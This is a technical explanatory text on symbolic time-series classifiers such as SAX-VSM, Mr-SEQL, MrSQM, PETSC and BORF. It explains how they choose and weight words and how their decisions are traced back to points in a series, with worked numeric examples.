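SFA and SAX are both non-linear because both divide by the standard deviation and bin the values. The Fourier transform in SFA is linear. Non-linearity therefore can't be what separates SFA from SAX, though Le Nguyen and colleagues suspect it is why the WEASEL papers leave out interpretability.

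The last letter of the SAX word "abdc" describes only the last quarter of the window, while the last letter of the SFA word "adba" describes the whole window. If that SFA letter changes to d because the imaginary part of the second wave goes from −2 to 2, the curve rebuilt from two waves falls by 1 at the second and sixth values and rises by 1 at the fourth and eighth. Few people could picture that from the letters. Because each SFA letter describes the whole window, Schäfer and Högqvist could lengthen a word without recalculating it, but this also makes the letters hard to read.

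SFA words are hard to read even for an engineer who is used to thinking in frequencies. The letters record a wave's real and imaginary parts, not its strength directly, and these parts change as the window slides, even if the wave is the steady hum of a motor. Take a steady wave that repeats every eight points, an eight-point window and the invented breakpoints above. As the window slides through one cycle, the first two letters can be dd, cd, bd, ad, aa, ba, ca and da in turn, so one unchanging wave produces eight different words, each with its own weight.

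### Drawing the curves behind a word

An obvious remedy is to run the transform backwards and draw the range of curves that a word allows. Schäfer and Leser drew such a picture for WEASEL, in which a window of 128 points becomes "ABDDABBB" and an orange band shows the signals that share this word. The papers on WEASEL+MUSE and WEASEL 2.0 repeat the figure. In all three papers, it illustrates how SFA works rather than explaining a classifier's decision.

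In the example window, the first letter of "adba" means only that a value is below −2.5, so the program needs a lower limit from another source. (Half the letters in "ABDDABBB" are also from the ends of the alphabet, so their bands have only one limit too.) The program can get the lower limit from normalisation, which fixes the total size of the waves. With that limit, the two waves that the word describes put the fifth value between 0.38 and 1.32 standard deviations above the mean. The original window is also high at that point.

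But the band leaves out the faster waves. For example, the window −1, 5, 1, 7, 5, 11, 5, 7 is the original with a strong zigzag added. Its standard deviation is 3.464, its four scaled Fourier values are −2.96, 2.38, −0.58 and −0.58, and its word is again "adba". Its fifth value lies exactly at the mean and therefore outside the band. A band that contained every window with this word would have to stretch at that point from 1.0 below the mean to 2.1 above it, so it would no longer show whether the curve is high or low there. A band drawn from the kept waves alone should therefore be labelled as a smoothed version of the window.

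SAX also fails to distinguish the two windows, since it turns both into "abdc", but its letters are easier to interpret than SFA's. The d means that the fifth and sixth values have a high average. This is true of both windows, and a person can check it by looking at two points.

How useful the band is also depends on the classifier. It works best for words like those of BOSS, which keep both the real and imaginary parts of the slowest waves. WEASEL may keep the imaginary part of a wave without the real part, which leaves the position of the wave's peak largely undetermined. Mr-SEQL may select only part of a word, so the remaining letters can be anything. WEASEL 2.0 has only one breakpoint per position, so every letter stands for a range that is unbounded on one side.

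A simpler picture that avoids these difficulties would plot the training windows that produced a word on top of one another. If the windows looked alike, the plot would show their shape, including any fast movement that SFA discards. Otherwise, it would show that the word has no single shape. The plot would cover only the training data, so a new series with the same word could still look different.

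People who use these methods through standard software have to make such pictures themselves. The documentation for *SFA* in aeon, a Python library for time series, lists no inverse transform. Aeon's documented defaults for MrSQM use only SFA words, so anyone who wants the more readable SAX words has to change the settings before training the classifier.

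## How does a classifier choose words and give them weights?

Sliding a window along a series produces a long list of words, many of which have nothing to do with the series' class. A classifier must decide which words to use and how much weight to give each. Early methods use every word in the training series and either compare the counts directly or take weights from a fixed formula. Later methods search a far larger set of candidate words, keep a small part of it, and learn the weights from the training series.

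### The bag of patterns

Jessica Lin and two colleagues introduced the bag of patterns in 2012. It is a table with one row for each series and one column for each word, and each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in that series. The table does not record where in the series a word occurs. If we swapped the two halves of a GunPoint series, only 31 of its 119 windows of 32 points would span the join, and the other 88 would give the same words as before.

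Ignoring the position of words helps a classifier recognize the same movement whether it comes early or late in a series. It hurts accuracy when the classes differ in the order of events, because a series with a dip and then a spike can have almost the same word counts as one with the spike first.

Lin's team gave a new series the class of the training series with the most similar row of word counts. According to Senin and Malinchik, the team got its best accuracy when it compared rows by Euclidean distance. Euclidean distance gives every word the same weight. If two series differ by ten in the count of an irrelevant word, that word adds 100 to the squared distance. A word that helps distinguish the classes adds only 4 if it occurs twice in one series and never in the other.

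### One bag for each class

Senin and Malinchik's own method, SAX-VSM, gives words different weights. (VSM stands for vector space model, a standard technique for comparing documents.) It pours the SAX words of all Gun training series into one bag and those of all Point series into another. Each word then gets a weight in each class:

weight = log(1 + f) × log(N / n)

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the bag of that class, N is the number of classes, and n is the number of classes whose bags contain the word. Text search uses the same formula, called tf-idf. The first factor rises slowly as the word becomes more frequent, and the second falls as the word appears in more classes.

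To classify a new series, the program counts its words. According to JMotif's *SAX-VSM Algorithm*, the series must go through exactly the same SAX settings as the training data. The program then compares the counts x with the weights w of each class by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_d w_d) / (‖x‖ × ‖w‖)

‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared counts, and ‖w‖ is the same for the weights. The classifier predicts the class with the highest similarity.

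This looks like another search for the nearest match, but the comparison of two classes is linear in the word counts. Let g be the weights for Gun and p those for Point. Both similarities contain the same ‖x‖, so it cannot affect which of them is larger. If we multiply by it and subtract, we get

score = x₁(g₁/‖g‖ − p₁/‖p‖) + … + x_d(g_d/‖g‖ − p_d/‖p‖)

The bracketed terms are fixed after training. Each is the weight of one word in a linear classifier with zero intercept, so the score is exactly the sum of the words' contributions.

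An invented example with four words shows how the weights come about. The logarithms have base 10.

| Word | Count in Gun bag | Count in Point bag | Gun weight | Point weight | Weight in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cba | 99 | 0 | 0.602 | 0 | 1.000 |
| abd | 0 | 99 | 0 | 0.602 | −0.894 |
| acc | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0.301 | −0.447 |
| bbc | 999 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a new series contains "cba" three times, "abd" once, "acc" twice and "bbc" five times. Its score is 3 − 0.894 − 0.894 + 0 = 1.21, so the classifier predicts Gun.

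The word "bbc" has a weight of 0, although it is over a hundred times more common in the Gun bag than in the Point bag. Both bags contain it, so its second factor is log(2/2) = 0. With two classes, SAX-VSM uses only words that never occur in the other class's training series. If "cba" occurred even once in a Point training series, its Gun weight would fall from 0.602 to 0.

Stray occurrences become more likely as the training set grows. In an experiment with millions of artificial series, Senin and Malinchik counted 48,164 words that occurred in only one or two of the three shapes. The remaining 19,160, or 28% of the total, occurred in all three and therefore had no weight. They regard this as an advantage because it keeps the lists of weights short. With two classes, it also makes the model easy to read, since every word that has a weight belongs to only one class. But the method discards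 evidence that a learned weight could use, and common words are the most likely to be discarded.

Another weakness of the formula is that it gives a word that occurs 25 times in one unusual Gun series the same weight as a word that occurs once in each of 25 Gun series, because f is the total for the class. Only the cross-validation that selects the SAX settings checks whether the weights classify the training series correctly.

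### Parts of words

A four-letter alphabet allows 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) sixteen-letter words, but SAX-VSM stores only those that occur. Long words still cause a more basic problem, because two words that differ in a single letter count as separate words.

Le Nguyen and colleagues get around this by also considering sub-words, which are unbroken runs of letters inside a word. The word "abdc" has ten of them: four single letters, three pairs, two triples and the word itself. A word of 16 letters has up to 136.

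A sub-word describes a stretch shorter than the window, but its letters still give heights relative to the whole window. If a 16-letter word describes a window of 42 points, each letter covers about 2.6 points, and a five-letter sub-word covers about 13. The sub-word describes the shape of those 13 points and, unlike a word from a separate 13-point window, also how high they lie compared with the other 29.

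Sub-words make the number of candidates even larger. There are 5.7 billion possible sub-words of one to sixteen letters. The 50 training series of GunPoint contain only a small fraction of them. But a 42-point window fits into those series at 5,450 positions, each with up to 136 sub-words, which gives up to 741,200 occurrences for a single window length. A program that created a column for every different sub-word and fitted a weight to each would spend most of its computation on useless ones.

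### How SEQL finds the next sub-word

SEQL (Sequence Learner) avoids writing out the columns. Ifrim and Wiuf developed it for proteins and other biological sequences (*Bounded Coordinate-Descent for Biological Sequence Classification in High Dimensional Predictor Space*, 2010). It records only whether a sub-word is present (1) or absent (0), so three occurrences count the same as one.

SEQL looks for weights that make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Let sᵢ be the score of training series i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the series is Gun and −1 if it is Point. For M training series,

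loss = log(1 + e^(−y₁s₁)) + … + log(1 + e^(−y_M s_M)) + C × penalty

penalty = ρ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) + (1 − ρ)(w₁² + … + w_d²)/2

The logarithms are natural. A series with a score of zero adds 0.69 to the loss. A score of 2 adds 0.13 if it is in the right direction and 2.13 if it is in the wrong direction. The penalty discourages large weights, and C determines how strongly. The first part of the penalty, the sum of the absolute weights, tends to leave most weights at exactly zero. The second part shrinks the weights of sub-words that tend to occur together. The user sets the balance between the two parts by choosing ρ between 0 and 1.

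SEQL begins with all weights at zero and repeats three steps:

1. It finds the sub-word whose weight would reduce the loss most steeply if it changed slightly.
2. It changes that weight alone, trying larger and then finer steps until the loss stops falling.
3. It recalculates the scores and goes back to step 1, unless the loss has almost stopped falling.

The steepness in step 1 is the size of the gradient. To calculate it, SEQL first works out a number for each training series:

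qᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(yᵢsᵢ))

For each series, q is the probability that the current model gives to the wrong class. Without the penalty, the gradient of a sub-word is the sum of q over the Gun series that contain it minus the sum over the Point series that contain it.

At the start every score is zero, so every q is 0.5. Suppose the sub-word "abb" occurs in 18 Gun series and 4 Point series. Its gradient is 9 − 2 = 7. Longer sub-words that begin with "abb", such as "abba" and "abbc", can occur only in series that contain "abb". If one of them keeps all 18 Gun series and loses all 4 Point series, its gradient is 9. If it keeps only the 4 Point series, its gradient has a size of 2. No extension of "abb" can therefore have a gradient larger than 9 in size. If SEQL has already found a sub-word that occurs in 20 Gun series and no Point series, with a gradient of 10, it can skip every extension of "abb".

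This saves a lot of work. In Ifrim and Wiuf's protein example, an alphabet of 23 symbols allows more than 40 trillion sub-words of ten letters. In the first round, SEQL compared the bound with the best gradient so far 1,113 times and stopped extending the sub-word in 1,104 of those cases. It finished after 54 rounds, the last of which took 11,336 comparisons. The choice is still exact, because SEQL skips a branch only when no sub-word in it could beat the best gradient so far.

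After the first weight changes, the series no longer count equally. A series' q falls from 0.5 to 0.12 if its score is now 2 in the right direction, and rises to 0.88 if its score is 2 in the wrong direction. The next sub-word therefore has to help mainly with series that the model still gets wrong. Once SEQL has found the best weight for "abb", the gradient of "abb" is zero, again ignoring the penalty. Any longer sub-word that occurs in exactly the same series then has a gradient of zero too, so SEQL avoids adding this duplicate and picks something else.

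SEQL can return to the same sub-word in several rounds, so the order in which sub-words enter the model need not match the order of their final weights. A sub-word with a large weight is also not necessarily the best single sign of a class. Ifrim and Wiuf show this in a model for proteins related to scorpion toxins. They fitted the model with the same search but a different loss function. In their patterns, x is a wildcard that can stand for any letter.

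| Pattern | Weight | Training proteins in the class | Other training proteins | Test proteins in the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGxC | 0.155 | 10 of 16 | 17 of 1,067 | 3 of 23 |
| CxC | 0.089 | 16 of 16 | 61 of 1,067 | 23 of 23 |

The pattern CxC occurs in every protein of the class, in both the training and test data, but has a little over half the weight of SGxC. A weight measures what a pattern adds to the rest of the model, so a reader has to check the counts to see how well the pattern separates the classes by itself.

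### Many window lengths and one set of weights

Senin and Malinchik choose SAX-VSM's single resolution with a search method called DIRECT, which divides the range of possible settings into boxes, tests the centre of each by cross-validation and subdivides the promising ones. For the artificial control charts, DIRECT found its solution after testing 43 combinations of settings, whereas a full scan of the word lengths and alphabet sizes for just one window length tested 432.

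Even the best single window length can miss useful movements, since a classifier may need both brief and long ones. Mr-SEQL, the method of Le Nguyen and colleagues, therefore runs SEQL separately at many window lengths. The lengths start at 16 points and increase in steps of the square root of the series length, which gives about a dozen lengths for a GunPoint series of 150 points. A sub-word never spans two neighbouring words. Le Nguyen and colleagues left out the wildcards that the original SEQL allowed because they expected the different window lengths to provide the same flexibility.

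Each run of SEQL yields a list of sub-words with weights. Mr-SEQL keeps the sub-words, labels each with its window length and other settings, and discards the weights. It then fits one logistic regression to all the selected sub-words. The same sub-word at two window lengths counts as two features. If the user also wants SFA words, Mr-SEQL adds the sub-words selected from them to the same list.

Refitting the weights makes sense because each SEQL run is independent of the others. If three window lengths all detect the same dip, each run gives the dip as much weight as it would need on its own. A joint fit can divide the weight among the three. Le Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding up the scores of the separate SEQL models, but the single logistic regression ranked better on average across the benchmark datasets. They expect many of the selected sub-words to be strongly correlated but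 do not filter them out, which affects how much a person can trust individual weights.

### Reading the GunPoint weights

Le Nguyen and colleagues published the ten most heavily weighted sub-words of a SAX-only Mr-SEQL model for GunPoint. The table shows six of them.

| Window length | Sub-word | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | cbaab | 0.066 |
| 53 | db | 0.062 |
| 53 | ddddb | 0.062 |
| 20 | bbbbaaaaaa | −0.054 |
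| 53 | bbbbbbbaaa | −0.056 |
| 53 | bbbbbbaaa | −0.061 |

According to the first row, the model adds 0.066 to the score if the series has a 42-point window containing a stretch of about 13 points that starts just below the window's average, rises past it, stays well above it for about 5 points and then falls part of the way back. This reading assumes that the model uses the same letter order as Le Nguyen and colleagues' worked example of SAX, in which "a" is the highest letter.

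The last row describes a longer stretch, in a 53-point window where each letter covers about 3.3 points. The series stays a little above the window's average for about 20 points, then rises and stays well above it for about 10. The classifier subtracts 0.061 if a window contains such a stretch. If letters were assigned to values in the opposite order, the first row would describe a trough and the last row a drop. Sub-words whose weights have the same sign favour the same class, but the published table does not show whether the positive class is Gun or Point.

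No sub-word in this model has much influence by itself. In logistic regression, a score s corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If the features are coded as 1 for present and 0 for absent, the presence of "cbaab" raises a predicted probability of 50% to 51.6%. A decision depends on many small contributions, and a list of ten sub-words includes only some of them.

Some rows also overlap. Any window that contains "bbbbbbbaaa" also contains "bbbbbbaaa", so both weights apply, for a total of −0.117. Likewise, any window with "ddddb" contains "db", and together they add 0.124. Reading the rows separately would underestimate the effect of the longer sub-words by about half.

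Six of the ten sub-words come from the 53-point window, two from the 42-point window, and one each from the 31-point and 20-point windows. (These lengths are 11 points apart and would not result from starting at 16 and adding about 12, so the published model must have had slightly different settings.) A model restricted to any one of these lengths would have lacked at least four of the ten most heavily weighted features.

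### MrSQM scores each sub-word by itself

Running SEQL at every window length takes time. Le Nguyen and Ifrim designed MrSQM, the Multiple Representations Sequence Miner, to choose sub-words faster. It scores each candidate with a chi-squared statistic, the kind of test that WEASEL uses to filter its words:

χ² = (O₁ − E₁)²/E₁ + (O₂ − E₂)²/E₂

O₁ and O₂ are the numbers of series in the two classes that contain the sub-word, and E₁ and E₂ are the numbers to expect if the class made no difference. Take "abb" again, with 18 Gun series and 4 Point series, and suppose that the training set has equally many of both classes. The expected number is then 11 for each class, and

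χ² = (18 − 11)²/11 + (4 − 11)²/11 = 8.9

As in SEQL, an extension of "abb" can occur only in series that contain "abb". The score is again highest if the extension keeps all 18 Gun series and loses all 4 Point series. The expected number is then 9 for each class, and the statistic is 81/9 + 81/9 = 18. An extension that kept only the 4 Point series would score 4. "abb" itself scores 8.9, and no extension of it can score more than 18.

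MrSQM compares this limit with the scores of the sub-words it has already found, keeping the best 500 for each resolution by default. If the 500th best has a score of 12, MrSQM rejects "abb" but still examines its extensions, since one of them might reach 18. If the 500th best has a score of 19, it drops the whole branch. WEASEL, by contrast, must store all its words before testing them.

MrSQM arranges the sub-words in a tree for this search. Each branch adds one letter, so "abb" sits directly below "ab" and directly above "abba". Each point in the tree holds a list of the places where its sub-word occurs. The program counts the extensions by checking the next letter at each of those places. When the search ends, the selected sub-words are those with the highest chi-squared scores.

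This guarantee applies to each sub-word individually, not to the selection as a whole. Le Nguyen and Ifrim point out that "aaab" occurs wherever "aaabb" does, so if one has a high score, the other is likely to have one too. The 500 best sub-words may therefore describe the same few events repeatedly. SEQL has less of this problem because its gradients change after each choice, whereas a sub-word's chi-squared score stays the same no matter how many similar ones MrSQM has already accepted.

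Le Nguyen and Ifrim's remedy is to select sub-words partly at random. They compared four strategies on 112 datasets: choosing the sub-words with the best scores, choosing them entirely at random, and combining the two in either order. The most effective was to draw candidates at random first and then keep those with the best scores. Each random draw picks a series, a position and a length, which produces a more varied set of sub-words but no longer guarantees that the program finds the best one. Another draw can also lead to a different list of words, so anyone presenting such a list as an explanation should repeat the training a few times to see which shapes recur.

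MrSQM also draws its resolutions partly at random. For each, it picks a word length between 6 and 16 and an alphabet of 3 to 6 letters. The window lengths grow by multiplication instead of addition, for example 8, 16, 32 and 64 points, so short windows are more closely spaced than long ones. For a long series of 1,024 points, Mr-SEQL would use 32 window lengths, while MrSQM in its smallest version would use about 10 resolutions. Users can multiply that number by a factor of their choice.

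A logistic regression then gives weights to all the selected sub-words together, as in Mr-SEQL. With SAX words, MrSQM's smallest version took about half an hour to train and predict on the 112 datasets, compared with about seven hours for Mr-SEQL.

### Patterns with gaps

The sub-words of Mr-SEQL and MrSQM have no gaps, so a single value on the wrong side of a breakpoint can prevent a match. *PETSC* (2022) describes a method that allows gaps between the letters and learns a linear model from the resulting patterns. With a gap of one letter, the pattern "aaabbb" also matches "aaacbbb". PETSC limits the length of a match, including gaps, to a multiple of the pattern's length. If the multiple is 1.1, a ten-letter pattern can span at most eleven positions, and a shorter pattern can't have any gaps.

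The basic version of PETSC ignores the class labels at first and selects the patterns that cover the most windows across the training data. It then counts the windows that each pattern covers in each series and fits a linear model with the same two-part penalty as SEQL. The penalty gives a weight of zero to many frequent patterns that do not help to separate the classes. However, the first step could leave out a rare pattern that would help to separate them. One variant instead selects patterns by how much their frequency differs between the classes, and on 19 datasets it was about as accurate as the basic version.

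To cover multiple resolutions, PETSC starts with a window as long as the series and repeatedly halves it. For a GunPoint series, the windows would be 150, 75, 37 and 18 points long. With the standard settings and 200 patterns for each window length, the linear model would start with 800 patterns.

Many of these patterns overlap, as sub-words do, and PETSC can remove some of them before fitting the weights. It measures the overlap of two patterns as the number of windows that contain both, divided by the number that contain at least one. In a test on the outlines of beetles and flies, the model first gave weights to 315 patterns and classified 15 of 20 test outlines correctly. After PETSC dropped patterns that overlapped by more than half with one it had kept, the model gave weights to only 38 patterns and classified 17 outlines correctly. The difference of two outlines could easily be chance,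 but 38 patterns are far easier to look through than 315. The gaps make the remaining patterns slightly harder to read, because a matching stretch can include a letter that the pattern does not specify.

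## How is a decision traced back to places in the series?

The words' contributions account exactly for a score. To show where in the series the decision came from, a program must also assign those contributions to time points, and different ways of assigning them give different explanations of the same decision.

### One contribution for each word

In an example series of nine points, a window of four points fits at six positions. The windows at points 1–4 and 2–5 give word A, and the window at points 6–9 gives word B. The other three windows give words with no weight in the model. The model records only whether a word is present. A positive score means the class is Gun.

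| | Weight | Present | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | | | −0.2 |
| A | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | −0.3 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Score | | | 0.3 |

The classifier chooses Gun, and the last column leaves nothing out. Without B the score would be 0.6. Without A it would be −0.5, and the classifier would choose Point. But A would have to disappear from both of its windows, since a single occurrence is enough to make it present. (A change to the series that removes a word also puts another word in its place, which may have a weight of its own.)

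The contributions add up as scores but not as probabilities, so a word's contribution has no fixed value in percentage points. Logistic regression turns a score of 0.3 into a 57% probability of Gun, and removing A, which contributes 0.8, would lower it to 38%. If other words raised the total score to 3, removing A would still subtract 0.8 from the score but would lower the probability only from 95% to 90%.

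If the model counted occurrences instead, A would contribute 1.6 and the score would be 1.1. Le Nguyen and colleagues do not specify whether the final logistic regression in Mr-SEQL uses presence or counts. Presence is more likely, because SEQL uses it to select the sub-words and the procedure for mapping a word back to the series divides the word's weight among its occurrences. If the model used counts, each occurrence would contribute the full weight.

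### How Mr-SEQL colours the series

Mr-SEQL combines sub-words from many resolutions, so the letters "cbaab" alone aren't enough to find a place in the series. The program also needs the window length, word length and alphabet size that belong to the feature. It starts with a value of zero for every time point and then does the following for each feature:

1. It turns the series into SAX words again, using the feature's own resolution.
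2. It finds every place where the sub-word occurs in those words.
3. It divides the feature's weight by the number of occurrences.
4. It adds that share to the series at each occurrence.

In the software that Le Nguyen and colleagues released, a configuration file stores the resolutions. According to the *Mr SEQL* documentation, the line "0 16 16 4" describes resolution number 0, with a window of 16 points, words of 16 letters and an alphabet of 4. One program reads this file, the selected features and the series, and writes a score for each time point. A separate script then colours the series.

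Le Nguyen, Gsponer and colleagues (2018) call the result a "meta time series" in an earlier version of the work, *Interpretable Time Series Classification using All-Subsequence Learning and Symbolic Representations*. It has one value for each point of the original series. Peaks mark regions that strongly suggest the positive class, and valleys mark regions that suggest the negative class.

In the example, A occurs twice, so each occurrence gets a share of 0.4. If every point in a window receives that window's full share, points 1 and 5 get 0.4 each, and points 2–4, which lie in both windows, get 0.8 each. B occurs once, so points 6–9 get −0.3 each.

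These nine values add up to 2.0, four times the 0.5 that the two words contributed, because each word's share is added in full to all four points of a window. If all windows had the same length, the multiplication would only change the scale of the picture. But Mr-SEQL's windows differ in length, so words from long windows add more colour to the series than their contributions justify.

The published GunPoint model has two sub-words with almost equal weights, "bbbbaaaaaa" from a 20-point window (−0.054) and "bbbbbbbaaa" from a 53-point window (−0.056). If each occurs once and colours its whole window, every point gets about the same shade, but the shading adds up to −1.08 over the shorter window and −2.97 over the longer one. A person who judges importance by the amount of colour would think the second sub-word mattered almost three times as much.

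### Other ways to divide the same score

The published descriptions are ambiguous about how the share is assigned to the points in a window. The printed procedure adds the share to one position for each occurrence, which could mean the first point of the window. In the 2018 text, each point in the segment receives "a proportional value from the coefficient", which could mean the full share or an equal part of it. *Robust Explainer Recommendation for Time Series Classification* (Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2023) defines a point's value as the accumulated weight of the SAX features that map to it, which suggests that every covered point gets the full share, as in the example.

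The table compares this rule with three alternatives.

| Rule | Point 1 | Point 2 | Points 3–4 | Point 5 | Point 6 | Points 7–9 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full share to every point in the window | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 2.0 |
| Share divided equally within each window | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.075 | −0.075 | 0.5 |
| Weight divided equally among all points that the word covers | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.075 | −0.075 | 0.5 |
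| Share to the first point of the window | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |

Dividing the share within each window makes the points' values add up to the words' contributions, so the amount of colour means the same for short and long windows. But the two rules below it in the table also give 0.5, so the sum can't be used to decide which points to colour. The model has no weights for individual points. A window gives the word A because of all four of its values together, so any division among them is a convention chosen by the person drawing the picture.

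Another possibility is to colour each point by how much the score would change if that point were altered enough to destroy the words that cover it. Altering point 1 would remove A from only one window, so A would still be present and the score would stay the same. Altering point 3 could remove A from both windows and lower the score by 0.8. Point 1 would therefore get no colour, although every rule in the table gives it some.

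The extra colour that the full-share rule gives points 2–4 is partly justified here, because those points support both occurrences. If the model used counts instead of presence, altering point 1 would lower the score by 0.8 and altering point 3 would lower it by 1.6.

### Which points belong to a word

Mr-SEQL's features are usually parts of words, so the program must also colour either the sub-word's own segment or the whole window. Le Nguyen and colleagues say they map each SAX word to "its corresponding segment" but do not say how they treat a sub-word. The choice greatly changes how much of the series is coloured. Suppose a 42-point window starts at point 40 and "cbaab" forms letters 6 to 10 of its 16-letter word. Each letter covers 2.625 points, so the sub-word's own segment runs from about point 53 to point 66, whereas the window runs from 40 to 81. For "db" in a 53-point window, the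 segment covers about 7 points, an eighth of the window.

The same question affects the example. Suppose the series begins 1, 2, 3, 4, 4. With a word length and alphabet size of four, and "a" as the lowest letter, the first two windows give "abcd" and "abdd". If A is the sub-word "ab", its segments are points 1–2 and 2–3. Point 2 gets 0.8, points 1 and 3 get 0.4, and points 4 and 5 get nothing.

Colouring only the segment locates the pattern more precisely, but it leaves out other values that affected the classifier's input. SAX normalises each window as a whole, so values outside the segment also affect its letters. For example, the window 1, 3, 3, 5, 7, 9, 7, 5 gives "abdc", and the sub-word "dc" covers its last four values. If the first two values rise to 9 and 11, the word becomes "dacb", which no longer contains "dc" even though the last four values are unchanged. One solution is to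 colour the segment strongly and the rest of the window faintly.

The parts of an SFA word don't correspond to separate segments of the series, so a map that includes SFA words must colour entire windows. The most accurate classifier of Le Nguyen and colleagues uses both SAX and SFA words. A map that shows only the SAX words of such a model leaves out part of the score.

Mr-SEQL drops immediate repeats of a word. The printed mapping procedure uses the same kind of transformation, so dropping repeats also affects the colouring. If a 20-point window gives the same word at ten successive positions, those windows cover 29 points, but the program records one occurrence and colours only the first 20 points. A program that recovered the whole run of windows could colour all 29.

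### SAX-VSM's heat maps

Senin and Malinchik coloured time series in a similar way in 2013, before Mr-SEQL existed. For each time point, they combined the tf-idf weights of all the words whose windows cover it, adding weights from the dictionary of the series' own class and subtracting weights from another class's dictionary. The colour scale runs from negative through neutral to high.

Suppose A occurs only in the Gun dictionary, with a tf-idf weight of 0.8, and B only in the Point dictionary, with a weight of 0.3. If the nine-point series belongs to Gun and each window counts separately, points 1 and 5 get 0.8, points 2–4 get 1.6, and points 6–9 get −0.3. These totals are not divided by the number of occurrences, which suits SAX-VSM because it classifies by counts, so a second occurrence of A adds to the score.

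In a SAX-VSM map, a positive value means that the point is typical of the series' own class, whereas in Mr-SEQL it favours the same class in every series. A Gun series and a Point series may therefore both have high values at the same moment in their SAX-VSM maps, even though the words there favour opposite classes. The class of a new series is unknown, so the program would have to use the predicted one. Senin and Malinchik drew their maps for training series, whose words had helped to set the weights.

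The heat map's colours are not exactly proportional to each word's contribution to the decision, because they use weights that have not been divided by the length of each class's weight vector. Two words with the same tf-idf weight in opposite classes get equal and opposite colours, even if one counts for more when SAX-VSM compares the classes. Colouring with the weights used in that comparison would correct this.

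When there are more than two classes, subtracting a word's weight doesn't show which other class the word belongs to. Senin and Malinchik illustrated their maps with artificial series of three shapes: a cylinder (a sudden rise, a plateau and a sudden drop), a bell (a gradual rise) and a funnel (a sudden rise and a gradual fall). On a cylinder's map, a negative stretch has the same colour whether it resembles a bell or a funnel. A word in both the cylinder and bell dictionaries is also a problem, because the rule could add its weight, subtract it or do both.

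Senin and Malinchik also drew some of their most heavily weighted words separately, as bold stretches on the curves. Unlike a heat map, these drawings show which shape and place each word corresponds to.

### What the colours leave out

A map adds up the contributions at each point, so evidence for and against a class can cancel out. Suppose B occurred at points 2–5 instead of 6–9. The score would still be 0.3, but under the full-share rule point 1 would get 0.4, points 2–4 would get 0.5 and point 5 would get 0.1. Every coloured point would favour Gun. The list of words would still include a contribution of −0.3, but the map would not show that the series contained any evidence for Point.

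Some maps also remove the signs. Nguyen and colleagues take the absolute values of Mr-SEQL's weights, which suits their purpose of ranking time points by importance. In the original example, points 6–9 would then get 0.3, only slightly less than points 1 and 5, and the map would no longer show that they counted against Gun. Rescaling the values to between 0 and 1, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as typical, also removes their original size.

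The map does not show the intercept either, because it does not come from any part of the series. If the intercept were −0.6 instead of −0.2, the score would be −0.1 and the classifier would choose Point, but all the colours would stay the same. A word that is absent from the series also gets no colour, even if its absence decided the result.

Explaining a decision among several classes takes more than one map. Le Nguyen and colleagues, for example, classify jumps as normal, with bent legs or with a stumble on landing. If a classifier computes one score per class, the same word can have a weight of 0.5 for "normal" and 0.7 for "stumble". The word then gets a positive colour on the map for "normal", although it raises the score for "stumble" more. To explain why the classifier chose one class over the other, the program should subtract one map from the other before colouring the series.

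The colours do not show which shape the classifier detected. A value of 0.8 at point 3 could mean that the series rises there, dips there, or stays high compared with the rest of a long window. The value could come from one word with a large weight or from dozens of words with small ones.

When words overlap, a map can be easier to read than a list. A list shows nested sub-words such as "bbbbbbbaaa" and "bbbbbbaaa" as separate entries, but a map adds their colours where they overlap to show their combined effect. A map also adds the colours when several window lengths detect the same event.

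A program can show both by printing the list next to the map. For each word, the list should give the resolution, the positions of its windows and its contribution, with the intercept on a separate line. A small plot of the matching stretch would show the shape. The default settings of *MrSEQL* in sktime, a Python library for time series, suit this because they train a logistic regression on SAX features alone. A person can then read the letters of every word in the model as heights, and the list accounts for the whole score.

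## What if a decision rests on a pattern that is absent?

A series can belong to a class because a pattern is absent from it, as when a machine fails to slow down before it stops. A saliency map cannot show this reason, since it can only colour points that exist. The Bag-Of-Receptive-Fields (BORF), the SAX classifier of Spinnato and colleagues, therefore draws the missing pattern next to the map.

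### How BORF makes and counts its words

A receptive field is a window that may skip points, like the dilated windows of WEASEL 2.0. With a dilation of 2, it skips every second point, so a field that starts at point 1 would not include a spike at point 4.

Unlike WEASEL 2.0, BORF never joins the end of a series to its beginning, so each of its words corresponds to a real stretch of the recording.

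The stride is the distance between the starts of successive fields. BORF always uses a stride of 1. A stride of 2 would halve the number of words, but the words for an event would depend on whether it began at an odd or an even point.

BORF turns each field into a SAX word with an alphabet of three symbols, 0 for low, 1 for medium and 2 for high. (In the earlier version in *A Bag of Receptive Fields for Time Series Extrinsic Predictions* (Spinnato, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023), the symbols also recorded slopes, as in 1d-SAX.) The window lengths are powers of two starting at 4, and the dilations are powers of two starting at 1, up to limits set by the length of the series. For GunPoint, 42 combinations of window length, dilation and word length give a field that fits into the series and has at least one point per letter. BORF counts the words of each combination separately.

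It also keeps a separate count for each channel, so the same rise in two sensors counts as two features. A user can add these counts together afterwards, as Spinnato and colleagues did with brain recordings from the FingerMovements dataset.

BORF makes no random choices, unlike MrSQM and WEASEL 2.0, so two training runs on the same series give the same words, and the ridge regression that follows gives those words the same weights. Training on different series can change both the words and the weights.

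BORF saves time when making words from so many combinations by computing each segment's average once and reusing it, since the windows share most of their segments. With windows of 32 points and four-letter words, the window at point 1 of a GunPoint series needs the averages of the eight points starting at 1, 9, 17 and 25, and the window at point 9 needs those starting at 9, 17, 25 and 33. Averaging every window separately would mean reading 119 × 32 = 3,808 values for each series. BORF instead computes all 143 eight-point averages first, getting each from the one before by adding a value and dropping another, and looks up four for each window. It then normalises them with the window's mean and standard deviation, which it also updates as the window slides. The time this takes depends on the length of the word and hardly at all on the length of the window.

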